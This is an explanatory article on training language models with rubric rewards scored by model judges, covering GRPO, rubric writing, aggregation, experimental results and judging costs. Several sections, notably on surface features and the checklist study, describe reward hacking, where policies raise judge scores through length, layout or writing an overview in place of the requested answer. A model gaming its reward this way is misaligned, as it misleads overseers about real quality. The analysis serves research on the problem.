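# Language Models as Judges in Training: Rubric Rewards for Open-Ended Tasks, Their Cost, and the Surface Features They Teach

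## Why open-ended tasks are scored by a model

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model scores the answer against the list, and this score becomes the reward that training tries to increase. Researchers have applied the method to medical advice, fiction, research planning and long reports. Such tasks make up a large share of what people want from language models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT use that puts open-ended generation (advice, explanations, brainstorming, creative writing) at 56.4%. A standing concern about the method is that the score can rise without the answer getting better.

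### What a program can check

A *programmatic verifier* is code that checks an answer exactly, by matching it to a key or running tests. For example, it can compare a language model's answer to 17 × 24 with 408, or run a date-sorting function the model wrote and inspect the output. Training on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

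A parent might ask what to do about a toddler's fever, a student might want an essay on the causes of the First World War, and a biologist might want a plan for a six-month project. Each request has many good answers, which may share hardly a sentence. An answer can also succeed in one respect and fail in another. Advice about the fever might be medically correct but omit the one symptom that means the child should go to hospital. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-ended tasks as having several valid solutions and several dimensions of quality, with partial success possible on each.

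A single request often combines requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check the first letters, but Lambert had to read the poem to judge whether it was good. Jin and colleagues separate the two kinds of requirements in their training for web applications. An answer with a broken format or faulty source code earns 0, and one that would fail when run earns 0.1. Only an application that passes those checks is scored against a rubric, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.

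Before language models could judge text, researchers tried to score free-text answers by comparing them with an answer key. Suppose a patient with a stomach ulcer asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and the key reads "Ibuprofen can make a stomach ulcer bleed." One model replies "No; take paracetamol, which is gentler on the gut." Another replies "Ibuprofen can make a stomach ulcer heal." Both replies fail an exact-match test. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and runs of words that an answer shares with the key, rate the dangerous reply higher because it shares six of the key's seven words and the sound reply shares none. Wolfe notes that such scores tend to correlate poorly with human preferences.

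Even a question with one right answer is harder to grade when the reply is in prose. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) points out that a grader has to find the answer in the text and then recognise it when it is worded differently. The paper also compared three language models with people on the second step, using 100 sampled outputs. Two of the models leaned towards "incorrect" and the third towards "correct".

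### Reinforcement learning on a language model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In each of hundreds or thousands of training steps, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-rewarded answers more probable.

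Most rubric training uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a close relative. The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with an average. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt, and the *advantage* of answer i is its distance from the group's mean reward, in units of the group's standard deviation:

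$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable.

If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In the standard form, every token of an answer has the same advantage, so if the winning answer happened to contain a bulleted list, training reinforces the list along with the content that earned the score.

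The DeepSeekMath objective also subtracts a *KL penalty*, a term proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the one that training started from. In older methods, such a penalty was the standard guard against optimising a flawed reward too hard. It is no longer universal, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, leaves it out. The penalty presumably holds back good changes along with bad ones. When Motwani and colleagues added it to their training on short fiction, the policy's win rate against its own starting point fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, meaning that it barely improved on that test.

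### Substitutes for the programmatic verifier

The oldest way to supply rewards is to have people rate answers or pick the better of two. This takes money, detailed instructions and time. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as running for six weeks, and puts a smaller one at about $500,000. Reinforcement learning also needs far more ratings than people can give while it runs. The DeepSeekMath training set held about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers to each, so a single pass would need over nine million ratings. A preference also records only which of two answers a person chose, without their reasons, and both answers may have been wrong.

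In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a large set of human comparisons, train a *reward model* to predict which answer a person would choose, and use it to score the policy's answers so that people don't have to score each one. The standards are stored in the reward model's weights, where nobody can read them, and changing them may require new comparisons. Reward models also learn incidental features of the data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases.

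The next substitute, *holistic judging*, needs a prompt and a capable model but no training data of its own. A *judge*, a language model that scores the policy's answers, considers each answer as a whole. It may give a score from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer for comparison, or choose between two answers. According to Lambert, models became reliable enough for this with the GPT-4 generation. The reasons for the score stay implicit here too, so a developer who sees a 7 can't tell whether the answer lost points for a wrong dose or a brusque tone. The judge can explain its score, but the reward is still a single number.

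A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, usually written for one prompt. The judge typically marks each *criterion* as met or not met. For the prompt about the toddler's fever, a rubric might require the answer to name a warning sign that calls for urgent care, ask the child's age, and avoid recommending aspirin. The first two criteria are *presence-based*, meaning that an answer meets them by including something. The third is *absence-based* because the answer has to leave something out. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a programmatic verifier is the limiting case of a rubric, with a single criterion that code can check.

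Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so many developers have a model draft them. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026).

A rubric leaves out any quality its author forgot to list, and a loosely worded criterion still requires judgement. Motwani and colleagues contrast a medical criterion, whether the response lists all side effects of a suggested treatment, with a literary one, whether the story has a clear plot structure. Applying the second is close to holistic judging. The vagueness may start with the prompt, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *QUBRIC* that open-ended questions yield vague rubrics. Narrowing the question to make the rubric more precise can introduce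 invented references that no model can verify. Every answer in the group then fails, so the group provides no training signal. A developer who uses a rubric also still depends on the judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the judge's quality as the trade-off for extending rewards beyond checkable tasks.

### From written principles to rubric rewards

Rewarding a model by written rules predates rubric rewards. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model works from a fixed set of written principles. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, the principles guided critiques of training answers and choices between pairs of answers, and those choices supplied preference data for reinforcement learning. Wolfe explains that this approach appeals for safety training because the rules change often, and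 editing a document is easier than collecting new human comparisons.

In 2023, benchmarks began using chat models as judges. Chen and colleagues single out two examples, MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by a language model, and G-Eval, which had a model grade text against stated criteria. In 2025, HealthBench used criteria specific to each conversation, and Gunjal and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics as the training reward.

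Chen and colleagues divide this history into five phases. Wolfe sees a gradual change in which judge prompts grew more detailed until they became rubrics, with no single paper responsible. The overlapping dates of the five phases lend some support to Wolfe's reading. Human ratings remain in use. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that model-written preferences perform comparably.

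### The assumption that judging is easier than writing

All of these substitutes assume that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than producing a good one. The dependence on this assumption is clearest when the judge is no stronger than the policy. Researchers call the difference in difficulty the *generation–verification gap*. The assumption is plausible, since most people can tell a gripping novel from a dull one without being able to write a novel.

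*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two better-supported versions of the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it, and for many computational problems a solution is easier to check than to find. Judging an essay fits neither version well, because an essay has no single fact to recognise and no proof to check.

Motwani and colleagues therefore tested the premise on fiction. A model wrote several stories for one prompt, compared every pair, and selected the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the selected stories with ones the model had written in a single attempt. The selected stories won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The margin grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. This is decent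 evidence that the gap exists for stories, but GPT-5.2 is also a language model, and a preference shared by both models would produce the same results.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the premise that judging is easier than generating. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models which answer better also tend to judge better. Judging could still be easier than answering at every level of ability, but the finding is a warning against expecting a weak model to be a strong judge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a specification is judging, whereas writing one is generation from scratch. If a model drafts the rubric, the premise applies only to the scoring that follows, and a list of everything an acceptable answer may contain is hard to complete. The premise is also less secure in training than in a single round of selection, because the policy keeps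 changing in whatever direction the judge rewards.

### Surface features and reward hacking

A tired teacher with thirty essays to mark by morning may want to reward understanding but tend to give better marks to long essays with neat headings and a confident "in conclusion." By spring, her students write long essays with neat headings because they have repeated what earned good marks before, even if none of them meant to deceive her.

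*Surface features* are properties of an answer's form, such as length, layout, tone and set phrases, that can change while its content stays the same. The mark is a *proxy reward*, the score that training optimises in place of the quality it stands for. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy without raising that quality, or while lowering it. The term does not imply that the policy intends this. A longer answer can be better, so someone has to check the content before concluding that growth in a surface feature is hacking.

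Checking whether training worked requires a second judge. The *training judge* gives the scores used as the reward, while a *reference judge* is a stronger model, or a panel of models, that researchers use only to examine the results. When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on fiction with a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its ceiling, but the policy's win rate against its starting model, with GPT-5.2 as reference judge, wavered and showed no consistent improvement. Such a gap is the usual symptom of reward hacking, although by itself it doesn't identify what the policy learned instead. A reference judge gives better evidence than the training judge, but its scores aren't ground truth. Ground truth may not be available at all for creative writing, since Motwani and colleagues cite only moderate agreement among expert human raters, about 0.6 on the kappa scale, where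 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

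## How a rubric becomes a reward

Training with rubrics adds two jobs to ordinary GRPO. Someone has to write the criteria before training starts, and a judge has to score every answer numerically during training. Developers do both jobs in several ways, and their choices affect which omissions a policy can make without losing much reward.

### Writing the criteria

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave each one a point value between −10 and +10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instruction on easing the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 points for not recommending professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or numbness develops. An answer can avoid this penalty only by including the warning,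 so the penalty pushes a policy to add it, just as a reward for including it would.

Gunjal and colleagues had models write the rubrics instead. Each model was given a question and a reference answer and instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion was labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common error or omission).

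One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid full correction can do harm. The rubric lists the formula and the figure of 150 as Essential, and the reason for partial correction as Important. A judge with little medical knowledge can check for the number 150. But any weakness in the reference answer carries over to the rubric, so a response that justifies a different safe dose would fail an Essential criterion.

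GRPO learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a rubric that every answer satisfies. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *RubricHub* by building rubrics in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from a sample response and a set of principles for good rubrics. The pipeline then merges drafts from several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Finally, a model studies two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that might separate them. The resulting dataset covers about 110,000 prompts, with an average of more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing.

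When Li and colleagues trained a policy on the medical questions from Rubrics as Rewards, replacing the original rubrics with their own raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Their rubrics came from newer models as well as a different procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure. A test on their own data is more informative. The policy scored 60.9 when trained with rubrics from a single prompt to GPT-5.1, and 66.2 when trained with rubrics from the full three-stage pipeline.

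In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), small models write answers of varying quality to an instruction, and a larger model then writes a checklist of the ways such answers can fail. Each item is a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The paper compares this method with having the larger model extract a checklist from the instruction alone, which tends to repeat the instruction. Policies trained on the failure-based checklists did better than those trained on the extracted ones on two of three benchmarks and equally well on the third.

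Experts can also grade a small sample of outputs instead of writing whole rubrics. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria that apply to every query. Before training, they checked that a judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had.

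*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer itself. It uses pairs of answers in which the preferred one is labeled. The writer produces a rubric, the judge uses it to choose between the two answers, and a correct choice earns a reward. Training alternates between the judge and the writer. Across a set of benchmarks for judges, the trained system averaged 74.8% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a model of the same size that was only prompted. The method needs no expert to write criteria, but it again depends on preference data.

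### What the judge reads and returns

In Li and colleagues' setup, the judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict. It doesn't receive the reference answer, so any information from that answer that the rubric writer left out of the rubric is lost unless the judge happens to have it already.

Under the judge's instructions, an answer meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them. Examples introduced by "such as" are optional, so an answer that mentions only cramps can satisfy a criterion about the stomach side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". If a criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", the judge marks a concise answer "false", which is the good outcome.

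This reversal may be hard for judges. Li and colleagues trained one policy with penalties and one without, and the one without scored higher on HealthBench, 66.2 against 63.2. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria and dropped such criteria from their method. Dropping them makes training steadier but removes some of the few criteria that could lower an answer's score for what it contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as presence-based, even though HealthBench keeps its penalties.

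Some developers use finer scales than met or not met. The judge in the query-rewriting work gives 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The checklist method samples 25 scores from the judge, each from 0 to 100, and takes the mean. It also has a model write a small program for any item that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, and averages the program's result with the judge's score.

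Judges are fairly reliable on single criteria, even when the task is vague, but they are far from exact. Across 940 criteria, Li and colleagues measured a kappa agreement with human graders of 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 to 0.80 for judges with 30 billion or more. Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge can match a typical physician and still pass many disputed verdicts into the reward. HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria, which *RubricsTree* (2026) calls unambiguous and therefore uses as a training reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that on these criteria the average physician scores only 0.65 for agreement with other physicians, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4.1 scores 0.71 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.62.

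### From verdicts to one number

Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The usual reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. It assumes positive weights. When some weights are negative, as in HealthBench, only the positive ones go into the denominator:

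$$s = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

An answer that includes everything desirable and avoids every fault scores 1, and a bad enough answer scores below 0. If the three neck-pain criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that explained how to correct the posture without giving the warning would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. An answer that suggested sending fewer texts and gave the warning would score 6/15, or 0.40, even though it omitted what the person had asked for.

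Another convention turns each penalty around, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* rescores HealthBench this way. With P as the sum of the positive points and N as the sum of the penalties, the new score is

$$s' = \frac{P\,s + N}{P + N}$$

The two neck-pain answers now score 0.45 and 0.55. All scores rise, but for a given prompt the conversion only rescales and shifts them. Neither change affects standard GRPO's advantages, so they are the same under either convention. For the same reason, the denominator in the first formula doesn't affect a standard GRPO update, although it makes scores easier to compare across prompts.

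The scoring procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any answer's negative score to 0, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies this clipping only to the average over all conversations. The difference is minor for a benchmark, but in training, clipping single answers would give a poor answer and a dangerous one the same reward of 0, so the reward would not push the policy from dangerous answers toward poor ones.

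Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge does the arithmetic, or something in place of it. It reads the prompt x, the answer ŷ and the full list of labelled criteria d_1 to d_k, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = f(x, \hat{y}, \{d_1,\dots,d_k\})$$

Implicit aggregation takes one judge call per answer, while explicit aggregation typically takes one per criterion. The judge can also let one terrible mistake decide the score, which a fixed sum can't do. But the developer gets no record of which criteria an answer met, and the habits the judge shows when rating answers without a rubric have more room to affect the score.

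### What the weighted sum teaches

For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an Essential criterion, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for a Pitfall. They phrase pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error. The wording of a criterion has to match the sign of its weight. For example, the bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall that reads "Does not mention the risks", and if its weight were positive, a judge that applied it literally would reward the omission.

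Take a rubric with two Essential criteria and one of each other kind. The weights add up to 3.9.

| Answer | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| Falls into the pitfall, meets the rest | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Misses one Essential fact, meets the rest | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| Has both Essential facts, misses the Important and Optional items | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| Misses one Essential fact and both lesser items | 1.9 | 0.49 |

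The instructions for the rubric writer define an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but the sum doesn't enforce that definition. An answer that lacks one of the two Essential facts gets 0.74, the same as one that has both but omits the two lesser items. Training will therefore tend to favour whichever items are easier for the policy to supply, and a background detail or a note on terminology is often easier than a fact the model hasn't learned.

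GRPO can make this worse. Suppose the policy can't produce the second Essential fact, so none of its 16 answers contains it. Eight of them include the Important and Optional items and score 0.74, while the other eight omit them and score 0.49. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the Important and Optional items more likely. Once all 16 answers include them, every answer scores 0.74 and the policy stops learning from this prompt, although it still can't produce the second Essential fact.

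Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the weights. If the eight better answers in that group had differed from the others only in the Optional item, worth 0.3, their advantages would still have been +1, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. An Optional item therefore has as much effect as an Essential one when it is the only item that varies. Weights matter when some answers in a group meet one criterion and others meet a different one. They have more influence in variants that skip the division, such as the one Motwani and colleagues use.

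Partial credit has a real advantage, which Bansal and colleagues set out for the case of a simple pass or fail. If each answer passes with probability p, all G answers in a group receive the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a pass rate of 10% and groups of eight, all eight responses fail 43% of the time, and each such group is wasted because its rewards don't vary. In one query-rewriting task, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in reward under a pass/fail measure, against 44% under a graded reward. The graded reward combined the rubric score with a measure of how well the search worked, so the increase can't be attributed to the rubric alone. Variation is also useful only if it tracks quality, since an erratic judge would produce plenty of it.

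### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues tested the full procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, gpt-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) scored them, and GRPO updated the policy over 300 steps. In the main medical experiment, they trained the policy on their own questions and tested it on HealthBench. The policy trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the same judge's overall ratings without a rubric. Implicit aggregation also did better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as potentially brittle.

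A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Physicians had already written rubrics for these prompts, so the experiment could compare human- and model-written criteria directly.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
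| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone adds about 8 points over the plain overall rating, and so does a rubric written without a reference. Together they add 12, so a large part of the benefit comes from giving the judge any specific information about what a good answer contains. The weakest rubric method beats rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, though the paper describes this improvement as significant.

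The 1.1-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and the model's is also too small to interpret. Elsewhere the paper reports 37.2% for what appears to be the same configuration that scores 35.9% in the table, which suggests that differences of about a point can arise by chance. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from. Without one, the choice of model made little difference. Rubrics from six models, ranging from Qwen-7B-Instruct to GPT-4o, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

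These scores have a serious limitation because gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Any quirk of the judge that a policy learned to exploit in training could also raise its test score. The baseline trained on overall ratings had the same judge, so this doesn't explain the whole gap, but the rubric-trained policies had a further advantage because HealthBench is itself scored by rubric. The science results are less vulnerable to these problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with an answer key, rubric training beat overall ratings by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller gain but one that a judge's bias toward certain writing styles can't easily explain.

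A policy trained on the same four generic criteria for every prompt (correct information, a complete answer, no needless length and practical usefulness) did worse than policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what each question requires. In a comparison that involved no training, *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that human-written rubrics specific to a query were better than coarser ones at identifying the good answer. A shared list can still work if the developer selects from it for each prompt. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this, and its policies came close to those trained on HealthBench's own rubrics.

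The rubric's specificity mattered more than its design. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, so neither the penalties nor the ranking of criteria measurably helped. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did not help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

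Rubrics seem to help weak judges most. In one test, judges of different sizes scored about 3,000 pairs of answers. Each pair had an answer approved by clinicians and a version that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse. A rubric made every judge more accurate, and the smallest ones gained the most. The test may overstate how much rubrics help, because many of the planted faults were missing details or warnings, which are the kind of fault a checklist catches.

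In training, the pattern is less regular. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the training judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 2.6 with gpt-4o-mini. The evidence for using small judges in training therefore comes largely from one model. A rubric also doesn't make a small judge as good as a large one. In the RubricHub experiments, where every judge had a rubric, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.3 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for the one trained with gpt-oss-120B.

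### Support from other groups

The checklist paper provides the closest independent comparison because it holds the judge constant. A 72-billion-parameter model scored pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a checklist and once with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. The policy then trained on the better and worse answer of each pair using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample new answers during training, so the policy has less opportunity than under GRPO to fit the judge's biases.

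| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions that code can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints satisfied) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

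The same judge made the policy worse on all five benchmarks without a checklist and better on all five with one. The small gain on IFEval is valuable because a program scores it. For the general requests, the evidence is mixed on whether style explains the improvement. Correcting for style increases the gain on Arena-Hard from 3.3 points to 5.6, but correcting for length reduces the gain on AlpacaEval from 2.7 to 0.9.

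The paper's title overstates its results. A policy trained with Skywork, a conventional reward model, scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and slightly beat the checklist-trained policy on Arena-Hard, though its score fell on FollowBench. Skywork is also better than the checklists at predicting which of two fixed answers people prefer, so accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to usefulness in training.

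*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also reports an early case of apparent reward hacking. Some policies learned to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The remedy was an extra maximum-weight criterion on every checklist. It required the answer to address the request directly, match its tone, and leave out excessive or off-topic information.

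In 2026, Motwani and colleagues reran Rubrics as Rewards on short fiction as a baseline for their own method, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. In comparisons by GPT-5.2, the trained policy's stories beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time. Its score on a separate writing benchmark rose from 77.0 to 80.3. These gains were modest and levelled off early, whereas their own method, which adds criteria during training and compares answers in pairs, kept improving.

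Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their medical rubrics to raise Qwen3-14B-Base from 22.8 to 66.2 on HealthBench. The general-purpose version trained by Qwen's developers scored 46.7. Fine-tuning the model first on highly scored answers from GPT-5.1 raised the final score to 69.3, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5. With rubric reinforcement learning alone, the model leads Qwen's own version by 19.5 points on HealthBench, but on tests scored without a judge it leads by only 7.3 on GPQA-Diamond and falls slightly behind on IFEval. GPT-5 is also far ahead on GPQA-Diamond, with 85.7 against 58.5 for the model trained with both steps. The model has become very good at satisfying rubrics, and an unknown part of its HealthBench gain reflects better medical advice.

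### The spread of rubric training

By the middle of 2026, rubric training had spread well beyond medicine and science, where it started. RubricHub alone covers medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, and its lead developers work at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. Bansal and colleagues, at the asset manager Vanguard, developed their query rewriter with financial documents in mind but tested it on general-knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues survey rubrics for single answers, intermediate reasoning steps and agents that carry out long tasks, including systems that write and revise their own criteria.

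The controlled evidence covers a narrower range than the applications. The policies in the experiments above have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most come from the Qwen family. Many of the largest gains are on HealthBench, whose scoring method closely resembles the reward.

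## What judging costs

The cost of judge calls limits which judge a developer can use in training. That cost depends on how many answers the judge scores, how much text it reads and writes for each, and the price per token. Judging also delays training, because GRPO can't compare the answers in a group until all their scores have arrived.

### A worked bill

Suppose a training run has 600 steps, with 96 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also sampled 16 answers and compared runs over 600 steps, but the 96 prompts are an assumption. Each step needs 96 × 16 = 1,536 judge calls, or 921,600 over the whole run. In this example, each call covers a rubric of ten criteria and uses 1,500 tokens of input (instructions, prompt, answer and criteria) and 300 tokens of output (verdicts with short reasons).

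Providers charge separately for input and output. For gpt-4o-mini, Yang and colleagues list $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so the cost of one step in dollars is

$$1{,}536 \times \frac{1{,}500 \times 0.15 + 300 \times 0.60}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.62$$

Each call costs about 0.04 cents, and the whole run costs about $373. The table also includes three other judges, at prices listed in 2026 papers. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the prices for GPT-5-mini and for an open model with about 9 billion parameters.

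| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One step | 600 steps | 600 steps, one call per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 9B model | $0.04 / $0.20 | $0.18 | $111 | $516 |
| gpt-4o-mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.62 | $373 | $1,894 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $1.50 | $899 | $3,433 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $13.82 | $8,294 | $38,707 |

In the last column, the judge checks each criterion in a separate call with 1,250 tokens of input and 30 of output. The total output stays the same, but the judge reads the instructions, prompt and answer ten times, so judging costs roughly four to five times as much. For a rubric with 30 criteria, about the average for RubricHub's medical prompts, gpt-4o-mini would cost about seven times as much with separate calls as with one.

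A developer who runs the judge on their own hardware can avoid most of this rereading. If successive requests begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result, a technique called prefix caching. Wan and colleagues confirmed from their server logs that, for each new request in a case, the server processed only the added tokens. The saving depends on the order of the prompt. If the criterion comes before a page of grading instructions, the server must reprocess those instructions for every criterion.

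The table's figures also assume short verdicts. If each GPT-5-mini call produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 300 tokens in total, the cost of the run would rise from about $900 to more than $5,900. A judge with a low price per token can therefore be expensive if it reasons at length. The cost also rises if the policy learns to write longer answers, because the judge has to read them.

### Waiting for verdicts

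A provider's rate limit can matter more than its price. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 that could process 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 1,536 calls in the worked bill would take nearly eight minutes per step, or 77 hours over the run. With a separate call for each criterion, they would take 32 days.

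Developers can avoid some of the delay by running the judge while the policy is still working. Wan and colleagues trained policies that operate a computer, whose GPUs sit idle while the computer carries out each action. Their judge summarises the steps so far during these pauses, leaving only the final assessment for the end. This shortened each round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. Within each round, the time not spent on the policy's or the computer's work fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. Essay writing has no such pauses, but a judge can score finished answers while the policy completes the others.

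### Comparison with human grading

Human labels already cost more than model labels in 2023. *RLAIF* (2023) estimated that choosing the better of two short summaries cost $0.67 with a human annotator and $0.06 with GPT-4. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, 100 to 200 times the gpt-4o-mini prices above. At the human price of $0.67 each, the 921,600 scores in the worked bill would cost about $617,000.

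Careful grading of long material takes much more time. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 recordings of AI agents using a computer, judging whether each agent had completed its task. Three annotators judged every recording, two senior reviewers settled disagreements, and the team rechecked the hardest cases. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per recording. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same set once for about $100, or ten cents per recording. Even at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the human labels cost about 160 times as much. The human labels are also better, and the team used them to measure how often the models were wrong.

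Experts are more affordable as rubric writers because they write each rubric once and developers can reuse it for every answer in later runs. If HealthBench's physicians spent half an hour on each of its 5,000 dialogues and their time cost $100 an hour (both assumed figures), the rubrics would have cost $250,000, half of Lambert's figure for a small preference-data contract.

### Fewer calls and shorter verdicts

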